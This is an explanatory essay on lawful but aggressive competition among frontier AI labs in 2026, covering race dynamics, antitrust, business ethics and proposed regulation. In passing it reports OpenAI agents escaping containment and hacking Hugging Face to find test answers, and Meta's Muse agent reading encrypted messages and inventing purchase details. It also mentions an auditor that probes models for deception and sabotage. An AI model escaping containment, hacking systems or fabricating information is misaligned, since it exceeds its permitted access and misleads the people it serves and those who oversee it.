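# Lawful but Aggressive Competition Between Frontier AI Labs: Whether It Does Harm, and What Market Rules Leave Unprotected

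## What the labs compete for, and which tactics the law allows

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. At the end of 2026, three American companies lead the field: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini through its AI division, Google DeepMind. They compete hard and mostly by lawful means, such as early releases, large hiring offers, exclusive deals, price cuts and political spending. Critics, including some lab leaders, say this competition endangers people who neither build nor buy AI, because it rewards speed over safety work. Others think competition makes the companies behave better. The dispute intensified in September 2026, when, within three weeks, lab leaders called for a joint slowdown, subscribers sued them for collusion, and the companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

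### The market

Observers disagree about who is ahead, and no lab has a secure lead. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, sees the main contest as between Anthropic and Google. In the third quarter, Pejic reports, Anthropic took in $17 billion to OpenAI's $10 billion, and OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's. Pejic puts Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI, the maker of Grok) well behind the top three, and notes that Microsoft and Amazon work largely with other companies' models. A week earlier, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, had described the main contest as between Anthropic and OpenAI. Parekh gave both labs the same model score and valuations of roughly $1.2 trillion each, and put yearly sales, at the current rate, at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI.

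Businesses are the customers that matter most to Anthropic. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) puts business spending on AI deployment at $177 billion for the year, more than four times the previous year's figure. According to the Menlo figures that Pejic uses, Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on direct access to language models, close to double OpenAI's share. The 55% figure deserves some caution because Menlo invests in Anthropic. It also leaves out much of Google's business, because Google bundles AI into its office software and cloud services. ChatGPT still leads among consumers, but by a shrinking margin.

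The labs also compete for capital and for the chips it buys. Anthropic raised $107 billion around its stock-market debut in autumn 2026, and Google had already announced plans to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out, as Axios reported in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Google also has the advantage of designing its own chips. By Parekh's count, Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion on computing power, and OpenAI $750 billion. A company with commitments this large needs its revenue to keep growing very fast, which would be a reason to hurry even without rivals.

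Researchers are scarce too. Fortune reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new hires to explain their decision to the companies they turned down. "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it," Amodei said. The labs also compete for government contracts, which are politically delicate, as the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI showed early in 2026.

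### Why being first might pay

The simplest reason is that a better model brings in customers and investors, whose money buys more computing power, which helps to train the next model. Pejic claims that cash often translates "linearly" into model quality. That is probably too simple, but the labs spend as if it were roughly true.

A stronger reason comes from automating AI research itself. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes the labs as racing to do this. If AI systems speed up the work of building their successors, a small lead could grow by itself. The end point is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a loose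 measure of research progress, and Anthropic said that full self-improvement had not arrived. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares, concluded that a bet on self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the bet fails.

The same logic makes stopping look risky. Long Yue, covering the June essay for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, highlighted Anthropic's worry that a developer might take the lead by secretly continuing to train during any agreed pause, since training runs are easier to hide than missile silos.

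There is a reasonable case that the lead is worth much less than this, because models of similar ability are close substitutes and rivals soon match any given level of performance at a lower price. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, cites estimates that the price of a fixed level of capability falls about tenfold each year. A million tokens (the word fragments in which labs measure and bill usage) from a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $60 in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024. Nicolas accepts all this and still thinks the labs can make money, because the returns go to whoever stays ahead. If that's right, falling prices keep the race intense, because they make each lead short-lived and the leading lab has to win the next one too.

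### Who bears the cost

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Suppose a lab sells access to a model, and a criminal uses it to find a hole in a hospital's software and steal files. The lab keeps its fee, while the hospital and its patients, who had no part in the sale, bear the loss. Anthropic describes risks of this sort to its investors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that attackers have already used AI to find vulnerabilities and write malware. Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic incident could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. Prospectuses list even unlikely risks, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is, but it does show that the company knows others could bear a large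 part of the damage.

Externalities can also be positive, which complicates any case for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. If AI brings cures sooner, delay also harms people, most of them third parties too.

A race to the bottom is competition in which each firm lowers a standard because its rivals do or may, until all of them are below the level they would have chosen together. For example, three labs might each want to test a new model for eight weeks. One fears losing customers and releases after six. The others follow, and then one tries four. Although no lab wanted four weeks, returning to eight alone would mean losing customers to the others. Amodei wrote that such a race, "spurred by commercial incentives", can make the risks of AI more acute. Evidence is needed to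 establish how far this has happened.

One standard that could slip is a lab's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. A lab that writes its own framework can also change it, as Anthropic did early in 2026. Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the revision narrowed the conditions under which Anthropic would delay a model that could pose catastrophic risk. The revised promise to delay holds only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead over competitors.

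Competition law, called antitrust in the US, prohibits agreements that restrain trade and the abuse or unlawful acquisition of market power. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published the essay calling for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the xAI business under its newer name) and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic and the other three companies. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported their claim that the companies had unlawfully agreed to slow down together, which would make the subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs do not object to a lab slowing down by itself. A lab may therefore choose its own pace, but it runs into legal trouble when it arranges with rivals to slow down.

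### Three groups of conduct

"Lawful but aggressive" covers less than everything a lab might do to win, and more than some readers will expect.

Existing law forbids some conduct no matter who does it. Two labs may not agree on what to charge for a subscription (price fixing). A researcher who changes employers may not take the old employer's secret training code (theft of trade secrets). A lab may not tell investors that a model passed a safety test it failed (fraud). Hardly anyone in the dispute defends these practices.

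Other conduct is allowed and ordinary, such as building a better model, advertising it, charging less because costs have fallen, and hiring people at the going rate. Rivals regularly lose sales as a result, which is how a market is supposed to work.

The argument is about conduct that the law generally allows but that somebody thinks it shouldn't, or thinks a responsible company would avoid:

| Contested tactic | What the lab does | What it competes for |
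|---|---|---|
| Early release | Launches a model sooner, leaving less time for testing | Customers, the technical lead |
| Loosened safety framework | Narrows or drops a promise about its own conduct | The technical lead |
| Large hiring offers | Offers a rival's researchers pay far above the usual | Staff |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key people without buying the company | Staff, technology |
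| Exclusive deal | Gets a supplier or distributor to promise that it won't serve rivals | Chips, customers |
| Access cut-off | Stops a competitor from using its models | Customers |
| Pricing below cost | Sells at a loss that investors cover | Customers |
| Taking refused work | Accepts a contract that a rival declined on safety grounds | Government contracts |
| Political spending | Pays for campaigns and lobbying over AI rules | Influence over the rules |

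Which group a tactic belongs to depends on the facts. An exclusive contract that is harmless when a small firm uses it may be illegal when a dominant firm uses it to shut out rivals. "Allowed" means only that no rule forbids the act in advance, and a court may still make the lab pay damages if someone is harmed.

### Three kinds of harm

People often mean different things when they say that competition "does harm", and one episode from early 2026 illustrates most of these meanings. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios.

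Anthropic lost business, and OpenAI gained some. This harm to a rival is not, on its own, a reason for public concern, since another company misses out whenever one wins a sale.

Harm to customers means higher prices, worse products or less choice. The Pentagon, the customer in this case, was not harmed in this way, because it chose to drop one supplier and found another the same day. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit do claim this kind of harm, saying that they will get less for their subscription money if the labs slow down.

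Harm to outsiders is the externality again. Critics of OpenAI's agreement told Axios that it leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns. If the critics are right, the people who pay for the switch are citizens who had no say in either company's contract. (Anthropic did get something for its refusal. Its app went to the top of Apple's download chart within days.)

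Reducing one of these harms can increase another. An early release at a low price hurts rivals and pleases customers, and it may endanger outsiders. A joint slowdown might protect outsiders but leave customers worse off. So evidence that competition has made AI cheaper and better doesn't resolve a worry about the hospital. Nor does a start-up's complaint that a giant has hired away its engineers show, by itself, any danger to the public.

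### Three positions

Most of those who take part in the dispute hold some version of these views:

- **Competition does harm and needs binding public rules.** Each lab keeps the gains from speed while outsiders carry much of the risk, so only a limit that binds every lab at once can protect them.
- **Competition protects the public.** Rivals keep one another's prices, quality and conduct in check, and an agreement among the leaders to hold back would hand the future of AI to a few private companies.
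- **Labs can change the race themselves.** By competing on safety and opening themselves to outside checks, labs can make good practice something that rivals have to copy.

The critic Dave Karpf is close to the first view. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he calls an unencumbered race for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and doubts that Amodei's industry should police itself. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, speaks for the second. He told Huamani that AI could kill us all if private, self-serving agreements between the most powerful companies control its safety.

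The third view's slogan is the "race to the top", Amodei's name for the hope that one firm's good practice will win it staff, customers or reputation and so spread to other firms. The view also has a document, the White House accord of September 29, which six companies signed (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia), according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it. The accord also didn't commit the companies to a joint slowdown. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg signed it, though *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) had reported twelve days earlier that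 he wanted no part of a cartel-like arrangement among the labs.

Amodei supports both legislation and voluntary action by labs. In June 2026 he called for binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that certifies American aircraft, with compulsory technical testing of frontier models. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), contains both proposals for legislation and a list of steps that Anthropic is taking voluntarily. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies five principles in Amodei's essay: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside a lab), a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Mowshowitz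 gathered from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will not pace alone.

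## The case that lawful competition does harm and needs binding public rules

The case for public rules rests on incentives, so it would hold even if everyone at every lab were sensible and well-meaning. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), an early statement of this case, describes a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which all developers would do better if they cooperated, but each believes it does better by not cooperating.

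Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Part of the harm that a frontier model can do falls on people who neither make it nor pay for it.
2. A lab earns more if it reaches a new level of capability before its rivals.
3. Safety work takes time and computing power that the lab could have spent on getting there first.
4. Each lab therefore does less safety work than it would do if the same duty bound all of them.
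5. None of this is illegal.

The proposed remedy is a common rule, meaning a limit or duty that binds every competing lab at once.

### An invented example with two labs

Suppose two labs have each trained a new model, and each can either test it thoroughly before release or rush it out. The numbers are invented and are in billions of dollars.

| What the labs do | Lab A earns | Lab B earns | Outsiders lose |
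|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A rushes, B tests | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| A tests, B rushes | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Both rush | 4 | 4 | 20 |

If B tests, A can earn 5 by testing or 8 by rushing. If B rushes, A can earn 1 by testing or 4 by rushing. Rushing earns A 3 more in either case, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B faces the same choice, so both rush. Each earns 4, but would have earned 5 if both had tested.

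When one lab rushes alone, it earns 3 more, but the two labs' combined earnings fall from 10 to 9, so its gain comes out of the rival's earnings. The contest for the prize is the part of a lab's gain from speed that comes from taking the lead from a rival. Researchers use formal models of AI races to study how much it matters.

If the labs agreed to test and kept to the agreement, each would earn 5 instead of 4. That gain of 1 gives them only a small reason to agree, and each would still have a reason to break the agreement, because doing so would earn it 8. The 20 that outsiders lose when both labs rush is far larger, but it doesn't reduce either lab's earnings. Outsiders would benefit from the agreement only because their interest happens to coincide with the labs'. If a faster race expanded the market for AI so that each lab earned 6 when both rushed, rushing would still be each lab's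 best choice and outsiders would still lose 20, but the labs would no longer want an agreement.

A tax, a fine or damages could make each lab pay for the harm its rushing does to other people, which is 10. A lab that rushes alone would then end up with 8 − 10 = −2, compared with 5 for testing. If its rival rushes too, it would end up with 4 − 10 = −6, compared with 1 for testing. Testing would be the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither lab would have to trust the other.

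Any charge above 3 would be enough, because 3 is what a lab gains by rushing. Officials could misjudge the harm quite badly and still get the labs to test. But a lab that expects to pay for less than 30% of the harm will rush, so a great deal depends on how liability works in practice.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield listed five conditions that favor cooperation, and each has a place in the table. High trust means that A is confident B will really test. Shared upside is the 5 that each lab gets when both test, and shared downside is the poor result when both rush. Exposure is what A risks by testing alone, and advantage is what A could gain by rushing alone, so cooperation is easier when both are low. They also thought that public statements could help by correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that developers' interests are more opposed than they are. Such statements might well be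 enough for two labs whose payoffs are close, but they do less for outsiders whose losses the labs don't bear.

### How well the premises hold

It's now hard to dispute that some of the harm falls on outsiders. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems. The incident is weaker evidence about competition, because it doesn't show that OpenAI was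 in a hurry and it happened during safety work, which supporters of binding rules want more of.

The market supplies some safety. A bank won't buy a model that leaks its clients' files, so a lab that wants the bank's money has to prevent leaks. But the market undersupplies safety that no buyer pays for, such as making sure that a stranger can't use the model to attack a hospital. The 10 in the example also has to be net of any benefits to outsiders from rushing, such as getting cures sooner. Anyone who thinks those benefits exceed the harm should want the labs to hurry.

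The benefit of arriving first is less certain, at least if it means winning for good. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* notes that returns to scale diminish and computing power gets cheaper, so later entrants with less money have a chance to compete. The International Center for Law and Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, which argues against aggressive antitrust enforcement, points out that the market has not tipped toward any of the big technology companies. Both points count against the idea that the winner takes everything, but they leave the argument mostly intact because it needs only a temporary lead that is worth more than the tests. The premise would fail if customers punished untested models so heavily that rushing was no longer profitable, which is roughly what believers in a race to the top hope for.

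Safety work costs money, including lost sales if it delays a new model. Parekh put Anthropic's current rate of sales at $81 billion a year, or about $1.6 billion a week. A week's delay would cost far less than that, because the old model stays on sale, but a lab would still rather avoid it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that labs could reduce catastrophic risks by testing jointly and pooling resources, and pooling is most useful when the work is expensive.

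Some safety work pays for itself, however. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, so labs will train for that without any rule. Other safety work doesn't pay for itself, such as the weeks a lab might spend checking whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. It's hard to tell from outside the labs how much safety work is of this second kind.

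No common rule exists, so the evidence that each lab does less than it would under one is indirect. Statements by lab leaders support the claim, and Senator Bernie Sanders's office collected several in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. These statements commit the speakers to nothing unless others act too, but they are what the heads of the two invented labs would say.

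Sanders's office also says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but that none has taken meaningful steps to honor that promise. Sanders is a politician arguing for a bill, and his office assumes that the conditions for stopping have been met, which the companies could dispute.

The weakest premise here is that none of this conduct is illegal. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask, in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" Karpf cites a similar point from Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, who thinks the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. When an AI system hacks another company, the hacking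 itself may well break the law.

But laws of this kind mostly apply once someone has suffered harm, and they don't tell a lab how long to test. The argument can rest on the weaker premise that existing law, as governments now enforce it, doesn't reliably stop a lab from rushing. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* offers some support for acting earlier, concluding that rules set in advance will probably work better than enforcement afterward. But the paper studies how AI markets are organized, so its conclusion applies to safety testing only by analogy.

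### Whether a lab that rushes does wrong

If the premises are right and a lab rushes anyway, within the law, does it do anything wrong? In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman gave the classic reason for thinking that it does not. He argued that an executive works for the company's owners and should generally make them as much money as possible. In his view, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires, or than is good for the company, is spending other people's money. He compared this to imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it, which is the job of a government that voters can remove. By the same reasoning, a lab head who delays a profitable model for the sake of strangers is taxing the shareholders.

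Friedman's argument leaves room for binding rules on the AI race. He wanted companies to seek profit "within the rules of the game", and accepted that society must use politics for some purposes. He also saw why voluntary restraint tends to fail: customers and employees can leave a scrupulous company for a less scrupulous one. When people objected that some problems are too urgent to wait for legislation, he answered that they should persuade their fellow citizens. So a follower of Friedman who worries about the hospital should take the matter to Congress rather than to Anthropic. Friedman warned of "the iron fist of Government bureaucrats", though, so he probably would not have welcomed a large AI agency.

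At one point in the essay, Friedman's rules include "ethical custom" as well as law, but he doesn't explain which customs count. If engineers generally consider it indecent to release a model before testing it, perhaps a lab has to follow that custom even on his view.

The philosopher Joseph Heath also defends the pursuit of profit, but asks more of companies. *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (Heath, 2007) starts by observing that competition is always a collective action problem for the competitors. When one runner trains for four hours a day, the others have to train as long to keep up, and the most talented runner may win just as before. When one seller cuts its price, the others must follow, and all of them earn less. Society accepts this, and even forbids sellers to agree to stop competing, because other people benefit. The labs' earnings in the invented example could also describe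 a price war. Rushing is objectionable because of its effect on outsiders, shown in their column of the example.

This is the basis of what Heath calls the market failures approach. Markets excuse companies from some everyday moral duties, such as being considerate to a rival, because competition normally leads to an efficient use of resources. By efficient, he means Pareto efficient: nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off, as the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his later book, *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, explains. The excuse no longer applies when a company profits from a market failure, such as an externality, market power, or information that the seller has and the buyer lacks. Heath's first rule is not to exploit market failure, even where the law permits it, because law is "a blunt instrument" that can't anticipate every harmful tactic.

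One of his examples is an epidemic of lead poisoning in Hungary in 1994. Paprika makers had been mixing ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead, into their spice to improve its color. Once some did it, others had to do the same or lose sales.

Heath's distinction between lowering a cost and shifting it onto someone else fits the labs well, though he doesn't discuss AI. A lab that releases a model two weeks early because its engineers have automated the tests has lowered its costs, while one that gains the two weeks by skipping the tests has shifted a cost onto other people. The two releases may look identical to the public. Heath says that managers are usually best placed to know which kind of saving they have made. His rule is therefore useful as a guide to conscience but hard for anyone else to enforce.

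Other philosophers doubt that the approach works. Endörfer and Larue, in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, object that it fails to rule out serious harms even in a perfectly competitive market. In real markets, they argue, it demands too much of companies if the aim is to achieve efficiency, and too little if companies give up that aim. *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World* (Steinberg 2017) argues more generally that the approach doesn't apply under non-ideal conditions. The AI market, for example, has few leading sellers, and buyers can't easily inspect what they buy, so a strict reading of Heath might condemn a good deal of ordinary business. But the case against rushing doesn't need the whole theory, because most people think it wrong to endanger strangers for profit without their consent, whatever they think about efficiency.

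### Holding back alone

A lab can reply that if it holds back alone, it loses its place and nobody is safer. Lawfare quotes a similar view from Anthropic, that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic also warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up.

The reply succeeds only if one lab's restraint reduces the total harm. In the invented example, each lab that rushes causes 10 of harm on its own, so a lab that tests while its rival rushes gives up 3 in earnings and spares outsiders 10. But if the rival picks up the customers and does all the harm that the two would have done together, outsiders lose 20 either way, and the careful lab gives up earnings without reducing the harm.

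Some real risks look like the second case. A criminal who can't use one lab's model to break into a hospital will use another's. The breach at Hugging Face looks more like the first, because tighter containment at OpenAI could have prevented it whatever other labs did. Rivals' behavior is therefore a poor reason for a lab to neglect its own containment.

Heath takes the pressure from rivals seriously and thinks that business ethics has neglected it. When one athlete takes steroids, the others have to take them or lose, whereas a surgeon who performs unnecessary operations gives other surgeons no new reason to do the same. Heath still concludes that a company should "take the high road" and accept the loss. Pressure from rivals may excuse misconduct, in the sense of lessening the blame, but it never makes the misconduct right. He concedes that competition would probably prevent any company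 from following all his rules in the near term, and he presents them as an ideal. That is realistic, but it means that nobody should count on this ethic alone to slow a race.

His last rule, that companies shouldn't oppose changes in the law meant to correct a market failure, may matter most for the labs. He gives the example of American carmakers, who lobbied against mandatory seat belts. Pressure from rivals is a weak excuse for breaking this rule, since a lab that supports a common rule doesn't fall behind competitors who must obey it too. A lab may still honestly believe that a particular bill is bad, and the rule shouldn't oblige it to support whatever a legislator calls a safety measure.

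### What the critics want from government

Karpf wants the state to enforce the rules. He mainly criticizes Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, which Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires them to and threatens heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, he writes, so evaluators earning a fifth of that would end up applying to work there. If the industry's own funders matched the salaries, the evaluators would hardly be independent. He expects their relationship with the labs to resemble the one between Arthur Andersen and Enron, the company it audited.

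The point about pay is good, and a public body would have trouble matching the labs' salaries too. Karpf is less convincing when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei called in June for compulsory testing. Karpf also makes the narrower complaint that Amodei favors only rules that give Anthropic an advantage. Even if that's true, such rules can still protect the hospital.

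By mid-September 2026 the labs had begun to cooperate without a rule requiring it. OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, and Amodei was asking the government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly, call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. They treat private safety talks as a stopgap and offer a structure for them to use until there is real leadership in Washington.

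Others ask for ordinary regulation. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* argues that the lack of enforceable, uniform safety standards will lead to a race to the bottom that harms society. A more recent Brookings piece, Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), takes the position stated in its title. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) call for a middle course between industry self-regulation and strict approval of every powerful system before release. Their rules would apply internationally and give civil society a voice.

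Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, now concentrates on legal mechanisms. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registers of frontier models and of autonomous agents, and regulatory markets, in which the government licenses private regulators that compete to oversee companies.

All these proposals also assume that a government can write and enforce a rule that does more good than harm, a premise missing from the numbered list. An article in City Journal argues instead that self-regulation offers the best prospect of sensible measures. It quotes a writer in *The Atlantic* who complained in 1881, with the railroads in mind, that capital and industry had outgrown the government, which suggests that such fears are not new. The example fits poorly with a defense of self-regulation, because Congress created a federal commission to regulate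 the railroads six years later.

The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on September 3, 2026, and it had not become law by early December. Casar said that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". As Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarize the bill, it would:

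- ban the development and deployment of AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity;
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models;
- create a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence;
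- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies;
- commit the US to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, with export controls among the tools.

The pause follows fairly naturally from the argument about competition, because it would bind every American lab at once and end when safety rules were in place. The permanent ban needs more support. If the problem is that labs test too little, the obvious remedy is to require more testing. A ban makes sense only if no amount of testing could make such systems safe enough. The ban is also very broad. It covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to match human performance, and a court might well find that this includes some models already on sale.

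Foreign developers pose a further difficulty because a U.S. rule would bind only labs within U.S. jurisdiction. Until other countries agreed to similar limits, American labs would be at the same disadvantage as a lab that takes time to test while its rival rushes.

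## The case that competition protects the public

Most defenders of competition between the labs accept that AI can be dangerous. They think a lab that has to win customers from rivals will take more care than labs that have agreed on how fast to go. They also think slowing down does harm of its own, because it delays new medicines and could give China the lead.

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated August 10, 2026, Mark Zuckerberg argues that a balance of power is the foundation of safety. His main fear is that superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, will be controlled by a few companies or governments, or will be a single system that nobody can check. "There is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence," he writes. He wants billions of people to have their own AI agents, and several leading labs to build models with different values, so that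 each can restrain the others.

### Why Zuckerberg and Huang rejected a joint slowdown

Three days after Amodei called for pacing, Zuckerberg replied on X that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, and that labs face "significant liability", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). As an example, he said Meta had delayed the release of Muse, its personal AI agent, for several months to make it safe and secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote. Later that month, he told NBC that he saw "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right", according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

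Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was blunter at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference on September 15, saying "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He said a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes Huang calling speed versus safety "a false choice".

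A week later the journalist Ezra Klein confronted Huang with a letter from more than 1,300 lab employees, who say that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing down on its own. Huang rejected the premise, according to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026). He said that nobody is pushing the labs to release untested products, and that if they really can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He added that it was new to him for company heads to seek exemptions from antitrust and liability rules so they could slow down.

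Huang is right that nobody forces a lab to release anything, but the employees are complaining about what a lab loses by waiting, and they can judge better than a supplier how much that matters inside a lab. Huang's own figures support their case. He said that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, whereas most labs put 80% into capability. He expects the labs' balance to reverse, and he supports outside safety auditors. But if he is right about the present split, competition has not yet produced the level of care he considers normal in his own business.

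Both men have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to the labs, and Meta is trying to catch up with the leaders. That's a reason to check their arguments carefully, though Amodei's company has interests too.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed Amodei's essay, but at Dreamforce he called it dangerous for a lab to slow down only if its competitors do, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026). Like Zuckerberg, he thinks a lab's duty to be safe doesn't depend on what its rivals do. In the invented example of two labs, this means each lab should test whether or not the other does. That is good advice, but each lab would still earn 3 more by ignoring it.

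### Whether customers pay for safety

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend it to pursue. Zuckerberg argues that customers will demand it. People won't want agents that don't do what they ask, he wrote in September, so labs have "a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned". If so, alignment work is also product work, and a lab that neglects it will lose sales. (Those who want labs to compete on safety deliberately are counting on the same demand.)

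Will Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has given labs strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor. One AI system holds realistic conversations with the model being tested, trying to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behavior, and a second system scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said that this gave researchers their first alignment measure to "hill-climb on", meaning that they could repeatedly make changes and check whether the score improved. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025, with improvements at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as models became more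 capable.

These results count against the idea that competition makes every kind of safety worse. They are weaker evidence that competition made the models better, because researchers might have built the same tools without it. Rinehart also says that xAI, which faced the same rivals, is "a different story altogether", so competition evidently isn't enough by itself. A test of this kind can also miss faults that its designers didn't think to look for.

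Rinehart borrows a more general argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who distinguished between anticipation, or trying to prevent harm in advance, and resilience, or building the capacity to absorb shocks and learn from them. Wildavsky favored resilience because each correction makes the next one easier. Rinehart concludes that stopping the search for safety because the next step might be dangerous also gives up the knowledge needed to manage the danger. Resilience works well for a chatbot that flatters its users, since the lab can see the mistake and train it away, but it works badly if the first serious mistake is one that people can't recover from. Rinehart says that nothing guarantees the trend will hold for much more capable models.

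Muse is an early and awkward test of Zuckerberg's version. Meta launched it in September after the delay he described, and by November 18 it had more than 10 million downloads. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Reuters, 2026) reported, based on internal company posts seen by the news agency, that the agent had got into encrypted personal messages, made up information about purchases, and sent users chats apparently meant for other people. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reported that one Meta employee received a reminder on her personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service.

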